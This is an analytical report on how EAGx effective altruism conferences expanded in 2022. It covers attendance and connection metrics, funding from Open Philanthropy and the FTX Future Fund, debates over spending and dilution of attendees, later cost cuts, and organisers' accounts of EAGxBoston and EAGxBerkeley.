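# The expansion of EAGx conferences in 2022

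## What EAGx conferences are and how much they grew in 2022

EAGx conferences are regional conferences for people interested in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and then do it. Its members work on causes including global poverty, animal welfare, pandemics and risks from artificial intelligence. Local community members organise each conference under a licence from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which contributes money, advice and software. CEA also supports university and city groups and runs an online discussion site, the EA Forum. It supported nine EAGx conferences in 2022, up from three in 2019.

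CEA also runs its own larger conferences, called EA Global (EAG). As in TEDx, the "x" marks an event that community members organise. At an EA Global, CEA's staff choose the content, process applications and produce the event, and people come from all over the world. Local organisers do those jobs at an EAGx. According to the event page *EAGxOxford 2022*, EA Global is mostly for people who have a solid understanding of the movement's ideas and already take significant action on them, while EAGx is for people who know the core ideas, want to learn what to do with them, and live in the region or come from it.

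Organisers differed in how much experience with EA they expected of newcomers. The *EAGxAustralia 2022* organisers had in mind people who had taken an introductory course or spent more than 20 hours on EA material. The *EAGxVirtual 2022* team encouraged applications from anyone who had just finished a first course or read a book on EA.

### What people do at an EAGx

An EAGx usually fills a weekend. The plan for EAGxBerlin in 2022 was typical, with an opening reception and career fair on Friday evening, then two days of talks, workshops and networking from 10 am to 10 pm. EAGxBerkeley had 110 sessions and a career fair with 31 organisations.

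Attendees spend much of their time in one-to-one meetings. They write a profile in the event app Swapcard, browse other people's, and book a time and a meeting point. At EA Global London in 2021, attendees reported around 12 such meetings each. *EAGxRotterdam 2022* advertised meetings with recruiters, funders and possible collaborators alongside the talks. This emphasis is deliberate. In guidance posted under the retrospective on EAGxCambridge, a 2023 conference, Ollie Base of CEA's events team tells organisers that CEA supports EAGx mainly to connect the community, in the hope that some of the people who meet will go on to work together. Introducing people to ideas, widening newcomers' social networks and seeding new local groups are lower priorities.

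Some survey evidence supports putting people ahead of content. SEADS, a group of Swiss data scientists, analysed CEA's post-event surveys from 2018 to 2020 to find which answers best predicted whether an attendee would recommend the conference. For the three EAGx events of 2019, answers about community, such as feeling welcome or meeting new people, predicted this better than answers about talks or logistics. But the link was weak, as the model explained 20% of the variation, and a correlation cannot show that meetings caused the enthusiasm.

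AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, takes up a large part of many programmes because reducing risks from AI is one of the movement's main causes. The mix of topics also depends on who invites the speakers. EAGxCambridge had nine talks and workshops on AI and four on global health, a less even split than its organisers wanted, partly because a colleague from the AI safety field had focused on booking AI speakers.

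### The years before 2022

CEA has supported EAGx conferences since 2016, according to Ollie Base's (2022) update on CEA's Community Events Programme, which funds them. Early conferences could be small. The Effective Altruism Foundation advertised roughly 300 attendees for the 2017 Berlin conference on its registration page, *Effective Altruism Global X Berlin 2017*.

In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, there were EAGx conferences in Australia, Boston and the Nordic countries. In 2020 all of CEA's events were virtual, including an EAGx in June. EA Global met in person again in 2021, but EAGx barely did. CEA reported that a planned EAGx on the US East Coast had been delayed. It supported gatherings in New York and Boston that October, but gave most of the credit for them to their organisers. A team in Prague prepared an EAGx for December, then postponed it to May 2022 when the Omicron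 wave of Covid arrived.

There was almost no EAGx activity in 2021, so the three conferences of 2019 are a fairer baseline for measuring growth in 2022.

### The nine conferences of 2022

At the start of 2022, CEA's events team promised in *The best EA Global yet?* to support "at least six" EAGx conferences, in Oxford, Boston, Prague, Australia, Singapore and Berlin. Rotterdam, Berkeley and a virtual conference joined the schedule later. The eight in-person conferences took place in seven countries. The EAGxPrague organisers billed theirs as the first in-person EA conference in a non-English-speaking country for more than three years.

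The size figures vary in quality. Those for Oxford, *EAGxPrague 2022* and *EAGxSingapore 2022* are targets that the organisers published beforehand. The Rotterdam organisers wrote afterwards of "up to 500" people, which seems to be a maximum rather than a count. The Berlin figure was published after the event on the local group's page, EA Berlin's *Effective Altruism Berlin*. The Virtual figure comes from a Forum post written during the conference weekend, *Progress Open Thread* (2022). Berkeley's figure is for registrations.

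| Conference | Dates in 2022 | Planned size (plan only) | Actual attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 26–27 March | over 400 | larger than EA Global London 2019 | *EAGxOxford 2022*; Ollie Base |
| Boston | 1–3 April | – | larger than EA Global London 2019 | Ollie Base |
| Prague | 13–15 May | over 500 | – | *EAGxPrague 2022* |
| Australia (Canberra) | 8–10 July | – | – | *EAGxAustralia 2022* |
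| Singapore | 2–3 September | over 200 | – | *EAGxSingapore 2022* |
| Berlin | 16–18 September | 500–1,000 | 900 | EAGxBerlin; EA Berlin |
| Virtual | 21–23 October | – | almost 900 | *EAGxVirtual 2022*; *Progress Open Thread* |
| Rotterdam | 4–6 November | up to 500 | – | *EAGxRotterdam 2022* |
| Berkeley (in Oakland) | 2–4 December | – | 600 registered | EAGxBerkeley |

Berlin drew about three times the crowd its organisers had expected in 2017. Oxford and Boston were both larger than EA Global London 2019, one of CEA's flagship events. The difference is harder to quantify, but 345 people gave their gender in the London survey that SEADS analysed, so Oxford and Boston must each have had more than 345 attendees.

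A later evaluation by CEA gives a total of 3,568 attendees at five EAGx conferences in the second half of 2022, although six took place in those months. In *CEA Community Events Retrospective*, Ollie Base lists the five as Australia, Singapore, Berlin, Rotterdam and Berkeley, leaving out Virtual. However, the total most likely includes Virtual's 900 or so attendees. Berlin, Rotterdam and Berkeley account for at most about 2,000 people, which would leave more than 1,500 for Australia and Singapore together, and the Singapore team had planned for a little over 200. The evaluation also uses survey results from Virtual.

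The nine conferences had roughly 4,800 attendees in 2022, assuming that Oxford and Prague met their targets and Boston drew only the minimum of 345. The true figure is probably higher, since 345 is a very low floor for Boston. CEA's three EA Globals that year, in London, San Francisco and Washington, D.C., had about 1,300 to 1,500 people each, according to its *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023*, or roughly 3,900 to 4,500 in all. EAGx therefore drew at least as many people as EA Global in 2022.

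The number of conferences CEA supported kept rising slowly after 2022, to ten in 2023 and eleven in 2024. But in-person attendance in 2024 was only about 3,000, even counting some smaller events called EA Summits. The 2022 conferences stand out for their individual size.

### CEA's totals for the year

CEA's annual review gives combined results for all of CEA's events: the three EA Globals, the nine EAGx conferences and 24 smaller events such as retreats. Total attendance, which counts a person once for each event they went to, rose fourfold from 2021. Connections rose fivefold, to around 80,000, and the average rating was 8.9 out of 10.

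A connection is CEA's main measure of an event. In the update from early 2022 it is a new contact whom the attendee feels comfortable asking for a favour. Later surveys spelled out that this could also be an old acquaintance whom the attendee had not felt able to approach before. To get a total, CEA takes the average number that survey respondents report and multiplies it by the number of attendees:

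total connections = attendees × average connections per respondent

For example, CEA calculated a total of 10,700 connections for EA Global London in 2021. About 900 people attended in person and reported an average of 10.24 connections each, or roughly 9,200 in total. Another 630 attended online and reported an average of 2.41 each, or roughly 1,500 in total.

The formula adds up the connections each person reports, so a connection that two attendees both report is counted twice. It also assumes that people who skip the survey make as many connections as those who fill it in. CEA thinks this probably inflates the total, because the most enthusiastic attendees are more likely both to respond and to meet people. The risk was modest at London, where 74% of in-person attendees responded, and those who did so before CEA offered free books as a reward did not report more connections than later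 respondents.

The 2022 figures are based on thinner samples. CEA writes that about 1,200 survey respondents at the three EA Globals reported over 36,000 new connections. That would be about 30 per respondent, three times the London average. Dividing by the roughly 4,200 attendees gives between eight and nine each, which is much more plausible, so the 36,000 is almost certainly an extrapolated total. If so, it is based on answers from fewer than a third of attendees.

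This figure can also be used to split up the 80,000 connections. EA Global accounts for about 36,000. The EAGx conferences in CEA's evaluation averaged 7.1 connections per attendee (7.8 in person, 3.7 at Virtual), so their 3,568 attendees made about 25,000. That leaves roughly 19,000 for Oxford, Boston, Prague and the 24 smaller events. These numbers are rough, but EAGx very likely produced close to half of the year's connections.

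CEA's final count for 2021 was 17,108 connections. The 2022 count of 80,000 is 4.7 times that, close to the fivefold rise in the review. Unlike the 2021 count, the 2022 count includes EAGx. Counting only EA Global in 2022, connections rose to 36,000, or 2.1 times the 2021 count. The rest of the increase came from EAGx and the smaller events. Leaving EAGx out of the 2021 count does not distort the ratio much, because so little EAGx activity took place that year. The pandemic is a bigger problem for the comparison because it reduced the 2021 baseline.

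| Year | Connections | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8,938 | without EAGx; all in person |
| 2020 | 15,521 | with EAGx; all virtual |
| 2021 | 17,108 | without EAGx; partly virtual |
| 2022 | about 80,000 | all events, with EAGx |
| 2022 | over 36,000 | EA Global only |

Comparing 2022 with 2019 avoids the pandemic years. Excluding EAGx, connections grew about fourfold between 2019 and 2022. There is no matching count of connections for EAGx in 2019, so the most reliable measure of its growth over those three years is the number of conferences, which rose from three to nine.

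Attendances grew fourfold and connections fivefold, so the average attendee reported about a quarter more connections than in 2021. The return to in-person events would have raised this average even if the in-person conferences had not improved, because online attendees report far fewer connections than in-person attendees.

Some readers of CEA's updates doubted that connections were worth counting. One commenter, Nuno, argued in early 2022 that admitting twice as many junior people would add connections among juniors while making it harder for senior people to find a useful match. Base replied that the events team basically agreed and was working on ways to measure whether connections led to anything. He added that about 80% of attendees in 2021 had reported an important professional connection, about the same share as at earlier conferences. CEA published a prototype dashboard of its main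 metrics with the 2022 review. When it released more data in 2023, another commenter praised the transparency but still found the connections figure of little use.

The 8.9 rating covers EA Global and EAGx together. EA Global alone averaged 9.02 when attendees were asked how likely they were to recommend it to a friend or colleague with similar interests. CEA later reported an average of 8.9 for EAGx in 2024 and called it similar to 2022. The three EAGx conferences in 2019 scored between 8.53 and 8.63, so ratings did not fall, and may have risen slightly, while the number of conferences tripled.

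## Who paid for the expansion, and the case for it

In early 2022 CEA offered to cover the whole cost of an EAGx conference and to pay its organisers by the hour. A year earlier it had offered each team a fixed grant and left them to find the rest of the money. Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund both made large grants to CEA in 2022, though neither set aside an amount for EAGx.

### Two offers to organisers

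CEA offered £14,500 per event for conferences in the second half of 2021. It restricted £10,000 of this to costs such as the venue and catering, and the other £4,500 was a stipend for the core team to share. Organisers had to avoid a loss by keeping to the budget, raising more money or charging enough for tickets.

CEA expected each member of a core team of three or four to work 100 to 150 hours. Each organiser would get £1,500 on a team of three (£10 to £15 an hour) or £1,125 on a team of four (£7.50 to £11.25 an hour).

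In early 2022 CEA set the default rate at $38 an hour, then about £28, which was roughly two to four times the old implied hourly pay. The 2021 terms were based on 300 to 600 hours of work for the whole team. For EAGx conferences in 2024 and 2025, CEA planned on up to 1,500 hours. A team that worked 1,500 hours for £4,500 would have earned £3 an hour.

CEA also asked organisers for less experience in 2022. The lead organiser of a 2021 conference had to have led projects of similar size and complexity, and earlier lead organisers included a professional event producer and the head of a tech startup. In 2022 CEA told applicants they needed no specific experience. They had to make a case for their event in 100 to 500 words, and could propose a retreat or a specialist meeting instead of an EAGx.

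It is hard to tell how much the new terms contributed to the growth in 2022. Covid had stopped most in-person events in 2021, so the older offer was never fairly tested. CEA had already scheduled six EAGx conferences while it was still inviting applications. The open call can therefore account for at most the other three, although better pay and a guaranteed budget may have helped all nine teams.

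### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy, backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was the largest funder of EA organisations in this period. It recommended $7.5 million for CEA in 2021 and $26 million in 2022. Both sums were for general support, which CEA could spend across its programmes.

The Future Fund, a newer grantmaker financed by the founders of the crypto exchange FTX, launched in late February 2022. By June, it had made grants and investments of about $132 million, including roughly $14 million for CEA. It described the CEA grant as general support for activities "including running conferences, supporting student groups, and maintaining online resources". *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) puts the grant at $13.9 million.

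The table lists these grants with the other general support in Open Philanthropy's list of grants to CEA. The grants may cover periods of different lengths, so they are only a rough guide to what CEA could spend in a given year.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $4.1 million | general support and community-building grants |
| February 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $7.5 million | general support |
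| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $26 million | general support |
| by June 2022 | Future Fund | about $14 million | general support, including conferences |
| January 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $4.7 million | general support |
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $11 million | general support |
| May 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $23.2 million | general support |

None of these records shows how CEA divided the money between its programmes, so the share that went to EAGx is unknown. Open Philanthropy made separate grants to CEA for particular projects, such as $8.9 million for a coworking space in Harvard Square, but its list of grants includes none for conferences.

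CEA could hardly have grown its events so much on its 2021 income. Each EA Global in 2022 and 2023 cost between $2 million and $3.6 million, so three in a year would cost at least $6 million before CEA spent anything on EAGx. That is most of what Open Philanthropy gave CEA in 2021, although CEA had other donors.

The Future Fund's grant may have made less difference than its size suggests. The fund's staff had expected that the best of the grants they found themselves, which included CEA's, would largely get funded anyway, and they reported that their experience was consistent with this. The fund was also not an independent judge of CEA. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, and one of its advisers, the philosopher William MacAskill, were trustees of CEA's parent charity until 2023, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements*.

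FTX collapsed in November 2022, after eight of the nine conferences had taken place. Kahn reported that the fund's leaders resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. It is unclear how much of the $14 million CEA received and kept. Effective Ventures later agreed to repay £3.34 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate, but that settlement covered a charity with many projects besides CEA.

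Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It announced on 18 November 2025 that it would keep the same mission (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### CEA's reasons for more conferences

When CEA invited people to run events in 2022, it gave evidence that its past conferences had worked. That evidence justifies holding more only if it also applies to additional conferences, which could do much less good than the average one if the people who gain most were already attending.

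CEA cites a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey of people working on longtermist priorities, meaning problems that could affect humanity's long-run future, such as risks from AI. About half of CEA's impact on the respondents came through EA Global and EAGx.

This is good evidence that conferences mattered to people who went on to do such work, but weak evidence for adding more. Half of CEA's impact could be a lot or a little, and it would be a poor return if conferences took up most of the budget. The survey also left out people who attended a conference and then drifted away, and it combined EA Global with EAGx in years when there were few of either. The 2022 conference in Singapore might have done better than the historical average because it reached people with no other event nearby, while Berlin might have done worse because it came only four months after Prague.

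The figure for demand is better evidence about an additional event. EAGxPrague received over 1,000 applications when its organisers had planned for 300 people, so CEA could expect to fill more places, at least in Europe. However, some of that demand had probably built up while the pandemic kept people at home, and applying takes little effort. The organisers also met part of the demand by planning a larger conference, without a new one elsewhere.

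The number of applications does not measure how much the extra attendees would gain or contribute. The best evidence on that is CEA's statement that the number of extremely strong applicants to EA Global London in 2021 surprised it, and that it had to reject or waitlist some of them. If EAGx was also turning away strong applicants, expanding would not have lowered the standard of attendees much.

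CEA's estimate of what it gained by enlarging the London conference is less helpful. It had doubled the size of the in-person event at short notice, and calculated that this added about 4,000 connections. But it assumed that a smaller event would have produced the same number of connections per person, which is what is in doubt.

CEA also argued that conferences help organisations hire. Its clearest example was an operations forum it ran in 2018. More than half of the attendees went on to take operations jobs at EA-aligned organisations, and in several cases the attendee or the employer credited the event. But people who attend a forum on operations careers are likely to be looking for operations jobs already, and a general conference for newcomers would have a lower success rate.

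By the end of 2022 CEA had some examples of results from EAGx itself. The biotech company Alvea hired someone for an operations role through EAGxBoston, and a senior civil servant who attended EAGxAustralia got a three-year grant for policy advocacy. Of the 64 top-scoring candidates for Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities, 13 had come through EA Global or EAGx. Five of the co-founders it accepted had connected with it through events, and the programme valued each at $250,000 or more, which makes at least $1.25 million in total. CEA noted that this figure did not subtract what would have happened anyway. The figure also did not separate EAGx from EA Global.

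The last reason was that organisers learn to manage projects, budgets and staff. CEA said it often recommended them for jobs afterwards. This benefit probably does carry over to an additional conference, because each new team gets its own practice. But a core team has only a handful of members, so training them could not justify a large event by itself. They could also learn many of the same skills on a smaller project.

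Together, these reasons made adding a few more conferences a sensible bet in early 2022, especially in places that had none. They did not show how many to add or how much to spend on each.

### Whether more newcomers dilute a conference

Nuño Sempere's doubts about CEA's connections figure also applied to growth itself. He used "junior" for people looking for opportunities and "senior" for people who can offer them.

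A made-up example shows how much extra juniors could dilute a conference. Suppose 100 seniors and 400 juniors meet at random. About 20% of a senior's meetings will be with other seniors. If another 400 juniors come, this falls to 11%. The juniors lose out too, because the share of their meetings that are with seniors falls by the same amount. Most of the extra meetings are between juniors.

Real attendees choose whom to meet, so the outcome should be better than this. Sempere thought the outcome depended on whether seniors could find better matches in the larger crowd or would be overwhelmed by it. He noted that separate events for seniors would restore their meetings with each other but leave juniors with fewer chances to meet them.

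He also felt that the average attendee at EA Global London in 2021 was less promising than in earlier years. He found it harder to meet people he learned from, and easier to meet people he could help. He admitted that he had become more senior, which could explain much of the change.

Another commenter pointed out that a lower average does not make a larger event worse overall. If attendance rises from 500 to 1,000, the 500 newcomers may gain more than the original 500 lose. This is a fair reply if the aim is to maximise total benefit, but it is less reassuring if a few senior people produce most of the value and stop coming.

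Ollie Base replied that the share of attendees who made an important professional connection had held steady at 80%, which is some evidence against severe dilution. But he called the data "pretty scrappy", and the question only recorded whether someone had made such a connection, so a senior person who used to make five and now made one would still count. CEA's review of 2022 gives better evidence, because people who worked full-time at EA organisations rated its events even more highly than other attendees did.

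The exchange was about EA Global, and the problem is somewhat different for EAGx. Regional conferences give newcomers an alternative to EA Global, which could protect senior people's meetings there. But EAGx conferences also need experienced people as speakers and mentors. With nine conferences in a year, CEA was asking more of the same small group, unless each region had enough experienced people of its own.

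### The argument over free spending

In spring 2022, members of the movement debated whether its new wealth was changing it for the worse. Conferences came up often because they were a visible way to spend money on the movement's own members. Several people had questioned one EA Forum writer about accepting transatlantic flights to EA Global. The writer thought most spending on members was probably worthwhile, but worried that it would put off people who cared about doing good and that free trips gave students a reason to profess ideas they had not examined.

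The second worry matters for CEA's evidence because strong demand for places is a less reliable sign that people value a conference if it comes with free food and travel. On the other side, one commenter had once been put off by the movement's reluctance to pay for retreats and student groups. They took it as a sign that members cared more about looking altruistic than about weighing costs and benefits.

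MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, argued for "judicious ambition". He accepted that extravagance could damage EA's reputation, and mentioned a conference at a grand venue that drew complaints even though the venue was comparatively cheap. But he thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little with its money than by wasting some of it.

His main calculation about events concerned introductory retreats. Suppose that a retreat costs $200 per person, and that an attendee has a 1 in 500,000 chance of being inspired to earn and donate $100 million:

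$100,000,000 × 1/500,000 = $200

At those odds the retreat breaks even, and MacAskill thought the real chance was orders of magnitude higher. An EAGx cost CEA about $845 per attendee in 2023, so by the same reasoning it would need a chance of about 1 in 118,000 per attendee. The nine conferences of 2022 had roughly 4,800 attendances. At the 2023 cost, they would have broken even if they had a combined 4% chance of producing one such donor.

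That required chance seems low, but nobody can measure whether a conference achieves it. It is also a poor guide to how much to spend, because even at ten times the cost per person, the required chance would be only about 1 in 12,000, which might still look plausible. MacAskill recognised part of this problem and said that organisers should choose the cheaper option if it had the same effect.

His optimism was also based partly on FTX. He estimated that the movement had spent about $200 million to raise more than $30 billion in potential funding, but an estimated $24 billion of that funding was the fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He thought the returns looked very good even without FTX, and warned that funding could fall a lot if the company crashed. FTX collapsed about seven months later, and he lost his best example of what outreach could achieve.

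### The cuts

CEA's spending on events had become a problem before FTX fell. In its review of 2022, CEA said it had put growth ahead of cost for most of the year, which it thought made sense given how much money the movement had at the start. The movement's finances then worsened gradually, and CEA was too slow to adjust. It missed chances to negotiate lower prices and make moderate cuts, so the events programme ended the year somewhat above the top of its estimated budget. CEA most clearly regretted its EA Global contracts, on which it believed it could have spent less without losing much impact.

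After FTX collapsed, CEA's events team gave three reasons to expect lower spending. FTX's money was gone. Open Philanthropy had less to give, partly because stock markets had fallen. And as the movement grew, funders had more alternatives, which the team welcomed. Only the first was a direct result of FTX's failure, so CEA would probably have had to spend less anyway.

The team expected to make several changes:

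- Travel grants would become much harder to get. CEA had previously funded travel to any EA conference that had accepted the applicant.
- Conferences would probably stop serving breakfast, lunch and dinner every day.
- People with higher incomes might pay more for tickets.
- Helpers at EA Global might go back to being unpaid, after a trial of paying them at two conferences.
- Some events might limit their numbers. CEA had been accepting everyone above a certain standard.

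Some of the travel spending could have been avoided by deciding on applications sooner. One commenter knew Australians who applied to EA Globals in 2022 about 90 days ahead and heard back only 30 to 40 days before the event. Another found flights from London to San Francisco for £400 to £500 when booked early, but they could exceed £1,500 at short notice. CEA agreed that it should review applications sooner. The savings would be smaller at EAGx, where most people travel less far and local teams handle admissions.

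In 2023 CEA also stopped making grants for retreats and other small events. It had concluded that EAGx was more cost-effective than the retreats it had funded, and other funders were still willing to consider funding such events.

### EAGx from 2023 to 2026

EAGx conferences continued after the cuts and became cheaper. The table shows CEA's cost per attendee after subtracting income from tickets and donations.

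| Year | EAGx conferences | Individual attendees | Net cost per in-person attendee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | – | about $845 |
| 2024 | 11 | 2,866 | about $580 |
| 2025 | 10–15 planned | 3,238 | – |

The net cost per attendee fell by 31% between 2023 and 2024. Part of the drop came from higher income, which rose from about 4% to 9% of costs. Before subtracting income, the cost was about $880 per attendee in 2023 and $640 in 2024, so spending also fell by more than a quarter. Effective Ventures reports a similar drop in CEA's conference costs, from about $900 to $600 per attendee.

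CEA supervised budgets more closely and pressed teams to negotiate. The organisers of the 2024 Nordic conference got 45% off their venue contract, saving about $93,000. Teams also began posting a shared basic recording kit from one conference to the next. Attendees' ratings stayed about the same, which suggests some of the earlier spending had added little to their experience.

The conferences also became smaller, though CEA kept their wide spread. In 2024 each EAGx averaged about 260 attendees, roughly half the 2022 average.

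Funding did not return to the terms of 2021, however. In 2024 and 2025 an EAGx cost between $70,000 and $280,000, including travel support and pay for organisers. The old grant of £14,500 was worth about $20,000, though it was never meant to cover the full cost. Most organisers still received pay, while some volunteered and put more of the budget into the event.

CEA began to support EA Summits, which local groups run for smaller communities at a cost of $10,000 to $30,000 each. Three summits took place in 2024, in Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa, with 409 attendees in total. A summit of average size would therefore cost roughly $70 to $220 per person.

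In 2025 attendance at EA Summits rose to 1,095, according to CEA's report on the year. EAGx attendance grew by 13% to 3,238, including a student summit in London that CEA considered similar to an EAGx. The report gives the growth as 20%, which does not match its totals. Together the two programmes reached about 4,300 people, compared with a target of 5,000. CEA's overall operating costs rose by only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis, so this second expansion did not depend on a large increase in funding.

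For 2026, CEA aimed for at least 10–15% growth at each level of involvement in its programmes. It deliberately set this target below the 20–25% growth it achieved in 2025, to leave more time for improving the programmes before expanding them further.

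## What the organisers of single conferences reported

The organisers of EAGxBoston and EAGxBerkeley published detailed accounts of how they planned their conferences and what went wrong. Both teams judged their own conference a success, so their figures and the mistakes they admitted are more useful than their overall judgements. Boston took place in April, while money was plentiful, and Berkeley in December, a few weeks after FTX collapsed.

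| | Boston | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Planning time | about 3 months | about 6 months |
| Applications | 1,283 | about 900 |
| Accepted | 1,005 | – |
| Registered | 950 | 600 |
| Likelihood to recommend | 8.99 | 8.5 |
| New connections per respondent | 9.61 | 8.1 |
| Cost | $484,882 | – |

### Boston: a thousand places in three months

The EAGxBoston organisers planned mainly for students. They estimated that about 1,500 students in the US had finished an EA course since the country's last EA conference, in 2019. They hoped for 1,000 attendees, 60–75% of them new or inexperienced. They wanted attendees to make as many meaningful connections as possible and leave excited about the movement.

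The Boston organisers put the cost at $536 per attendee, which implies about 905 attendees. But 935 people answered the first survey question, so the cost per attendee was probably no more than $519. Counting about 900 people at Boston raises the estimated attendance at all nine conferences from 4,800 to roughly 5,400.

The conference went over budget, though the original budget was for a smaller event. The venue and catering cost much more than at EA Global in London, but about as much as the other quotes the team received in Boston. Much of the overspend therefore came from the choice of city and the number of attendees.

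The short timetable made things worse. The team took a long time to settle on a date, and could not book suppliers or speakers until it had one. It then spent two or three weeks longer than necessary choosing a venue. Suppliers had to rush, and the organisers had to work almost full-time from the start. They thought they might have lost 25–50% of their time to routine emails that a volunteer could have answered.

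Late applications had a more direct effect on cost. About 100 arrived after the deadline, mostly from people who had been to EA conferences before. The team did not know its final numbers until a few days before the event, so it gave caterers and other suppliers deliberately high estimates. Processing the late applications also took up to one person's full-time work in the busiest week.

EAGxNYC, a 2023 conference in New York, had the same problem even though its organisers had read advice to start early. It received 24% of its applications in the last four days. The venue charged per person for food and space, and the organisers overestimated numbers to avoid running short. When they realised they were paying for people who would not come, they let in some late applicants. This made sense because those places were already paid for, but the organisers regretted adding to the impression that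 deadlines are optional. One commenter suggested charging late applicants an extra $50 a day, which would be easier to enforce than turning away someone valuable.

Most people at EAGxBoston paid nothing. The EAGxBoston announcement set the ticket price at $50, made tickets free for students and offered help with travel. The organisers argued that charging everyone would have cut the cost by only about 25%. Even a 25% cut would have required a ticket price of about $130, because 950 people paying $50 each would have covered less than 10% of the cost.

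The Boston organisers also noted that venue professionals estimated a ticket to a similar event would cost $400 to $800. This suggests that Boston was not unusually expensive to run. It does not show that the conference was worth the money, because attendees never had to decide whether it was worth that much to them, as people buying such a ticket do.

### Berkeley: an early start and an expensive venue

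The Berkeley team aimed to do everything earlier than CEA's standard timetable, and one organiser found the event itself "pleasantly boring". Even so, the team found only one venue in the Bay Area that was large enough, and that venue's only free weekend left in 2022 fell during university exams.

The EAGxBerkeley contract set a minimum spend on food and drink, all of which had to come from the hotel's own caterers, and a minimum of 75 hotel rooms. Cutting meals under such a contract saves money only until the bill falls to the minimum. The organisers said afterwards that they would consider a smaller and cheaper conference in university rooms. They had more success cutting costs outside the contract. They were quoted $20,000 to record talks in one room, but found a way to do it for less than $650 a room.

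The team provided five meals and no snacks. Food drew most of the negative feedback, with an average rating of 7.2 out of 10. Boston's announcement had also promised five meals, but with snacks throughout the weekend, so the lack of snacks may have mattered more than the number of meals. One attendee would have accepted much worse food in exchange for more meals, because meals were a good time to talk to people. If others felt the same, serving simpler food would have been a better way to save money than serving fewer meals.

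AI safety featured heavily in the programme because many of the field's organisations are nearby and supplied both speakers and interested applicants. Some attendees said career and research advice from AI safety researchers was the most valuable part of the weekend. Others found the conference too focused on the subject and wanted an easier way to find people interested in other causes.

Several people complained that there were too many students for the number of professionals. One described unstaffed career fair stalls, and meetups with too few professionals to help the students. Another spent much of the time being asked for advice by very junior students, and often didn't have the answers. Sempere had worried about this dilution, but Berkeley was much smaller than Boston, so the mix of attendees mattered more than the size. The organisers had aimed mainly at US college students, and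 one organiser wished more had come. It is unclear how widespread the complaint was, since other attendees thought Berkeley was at least as good as EA Global in San Francisco.

The conference also attracted unwanted attention from journalists after FTX's collapse. CEA's community health team, which deals with problems within the movement, advised the organisers to consider setting aside places to talk about FTX. The mood that month may have lowered Berkeley's ratings, but the survey doesn't separate this effect from those of the food and the mix of attendees.

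### How far to trust the two surveys

Boston's recommendation score was half a point higher than Berkeley's. Individual scores at the 2019 EAGx conferences had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, according to SEADS. If the spread was similar in 2022, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large with about 900 answers from Boston and 200 from Berkeley.

But the two teams collected their answers differently. At Boston, attendees filled in the form together in silence at the end of the conference, so nearly everyone answered the first question, though they may have been in an unusually good mood. At Berkeley, only 34% responded. If the other 66% would have given an average of 7.5, Berkeley's true score would be about 7.8.

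The number of answers to Boston's survey fell from 935 on the first question to only about 50 on some later ones, and the people who kept going were not typical. About 45% of attendees had described themselves as female when they applied, compared with 26.64% of those who answered the survey's gender question. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, though the organisers wondered whether it did. A share of 26.64% requires at least 214 answers, and a random sample of that size would almost never be so far off. Boston's overall score is therefore more reliable than its averages on later questions, such as its 4.56 out of 5 for how welcome people felt.

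The Boston team also had doubts about counting connections, because someone who swaps numbers with ten people at a party reports more of them than someone who meets two future co-founders. The team thought its average was high partly because many attendees were new and had spent the pandemic without meeting anyone else in the movement. Excluding a few extreme answers, respondents at Berkeley already knew about ten people in the movement well enough to ask for a favour. An average of eight new connections would have nearly doubled that number, if the connections lasted.

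### Whether one career change would repay Boston

The Boston organisers defended their spending by valuing a young person's full commitment to a high-impact career at $1 million. They argued that one such change would pay for the conference, and that this amounted to a shift of only about 0.1% per attendee. The number of career changes needed to break even is:

career changes needed = cost ÷ (value of each change × share due to the conference)

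If a career change is worth $1 million and the conference gets all the credit for it, the conference needed to produce about half a career change ($484,882 ÷ $1,000,000) to break even. That is roughly 0.05% of a career per attendee, half the effect that the organisers had in mind.

The weak point is the $1 million, a rough figure for a typical graduate's lifetime earnings that the organisers used as a conservative estimate of what a career is worth. The student would have had a job anyway, and might have done some good in it, so the conference can add only the difference between the two careers. The organisers thought a high-impact career could be worth orders of magnitude more than $1 million, but they also accepted that some commitments to one might lead to nothing of value.

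A donation pledge gives a more concrete figure. Someone who earns $1 million over a lifetime and gives away 10% donates $100,000. Boston would have needed about five people to make and keep such a pledge because of the conference.

It is also hard to know how much credit the conference deserves for a career change. Many attendees had already taken an EA course, and some would have chosen a high-impact career without going to Boston. If the conference deserved 10% of the credit for each change, it would have needed about five career changes worth $1 million each, or 48 worth $100,000 each. The second figure is about one attendee in 19, much more than the organisers' argument required.

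The organisers thought a 0.1% shift was likely, given what attendees had told them. Their survey on the last day asked attendees how motivated the conference had made them to pursue a high-impact project or career. Someone can feel very motivated then and still take the job they would have taken anyway. To test the argument, CEA would have to compare what attendees and similar non-attendees had done years later.

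### Accounts of the other seven conferences

Oxford took place the weekend before Boston, and people could apply to both on one form. The organisers steered people from the Americas to Boston and those from Europe to Oxford. They encouraged people who needed a visa for either country to choose Oxford, because US visas were harder to get and cost more. They estimated that only about 30 people attended both conferences, so the two reached largely separate groups, which strengthens the case for having run both.

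EAGxPrague had a programme track on adapting EA ideas to different countries and cultures, including translating books. Much of its team went on to organise *Prague Fall Season*, a series of events intended to bring 30 to 60 people to the city for longer stays and a few hundred for short visits. Prague already had about 20 people working full-time at or with organisations the team considered high-impact, and a new research group on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A conference in a city like this can introduce visitors to a community they might join.

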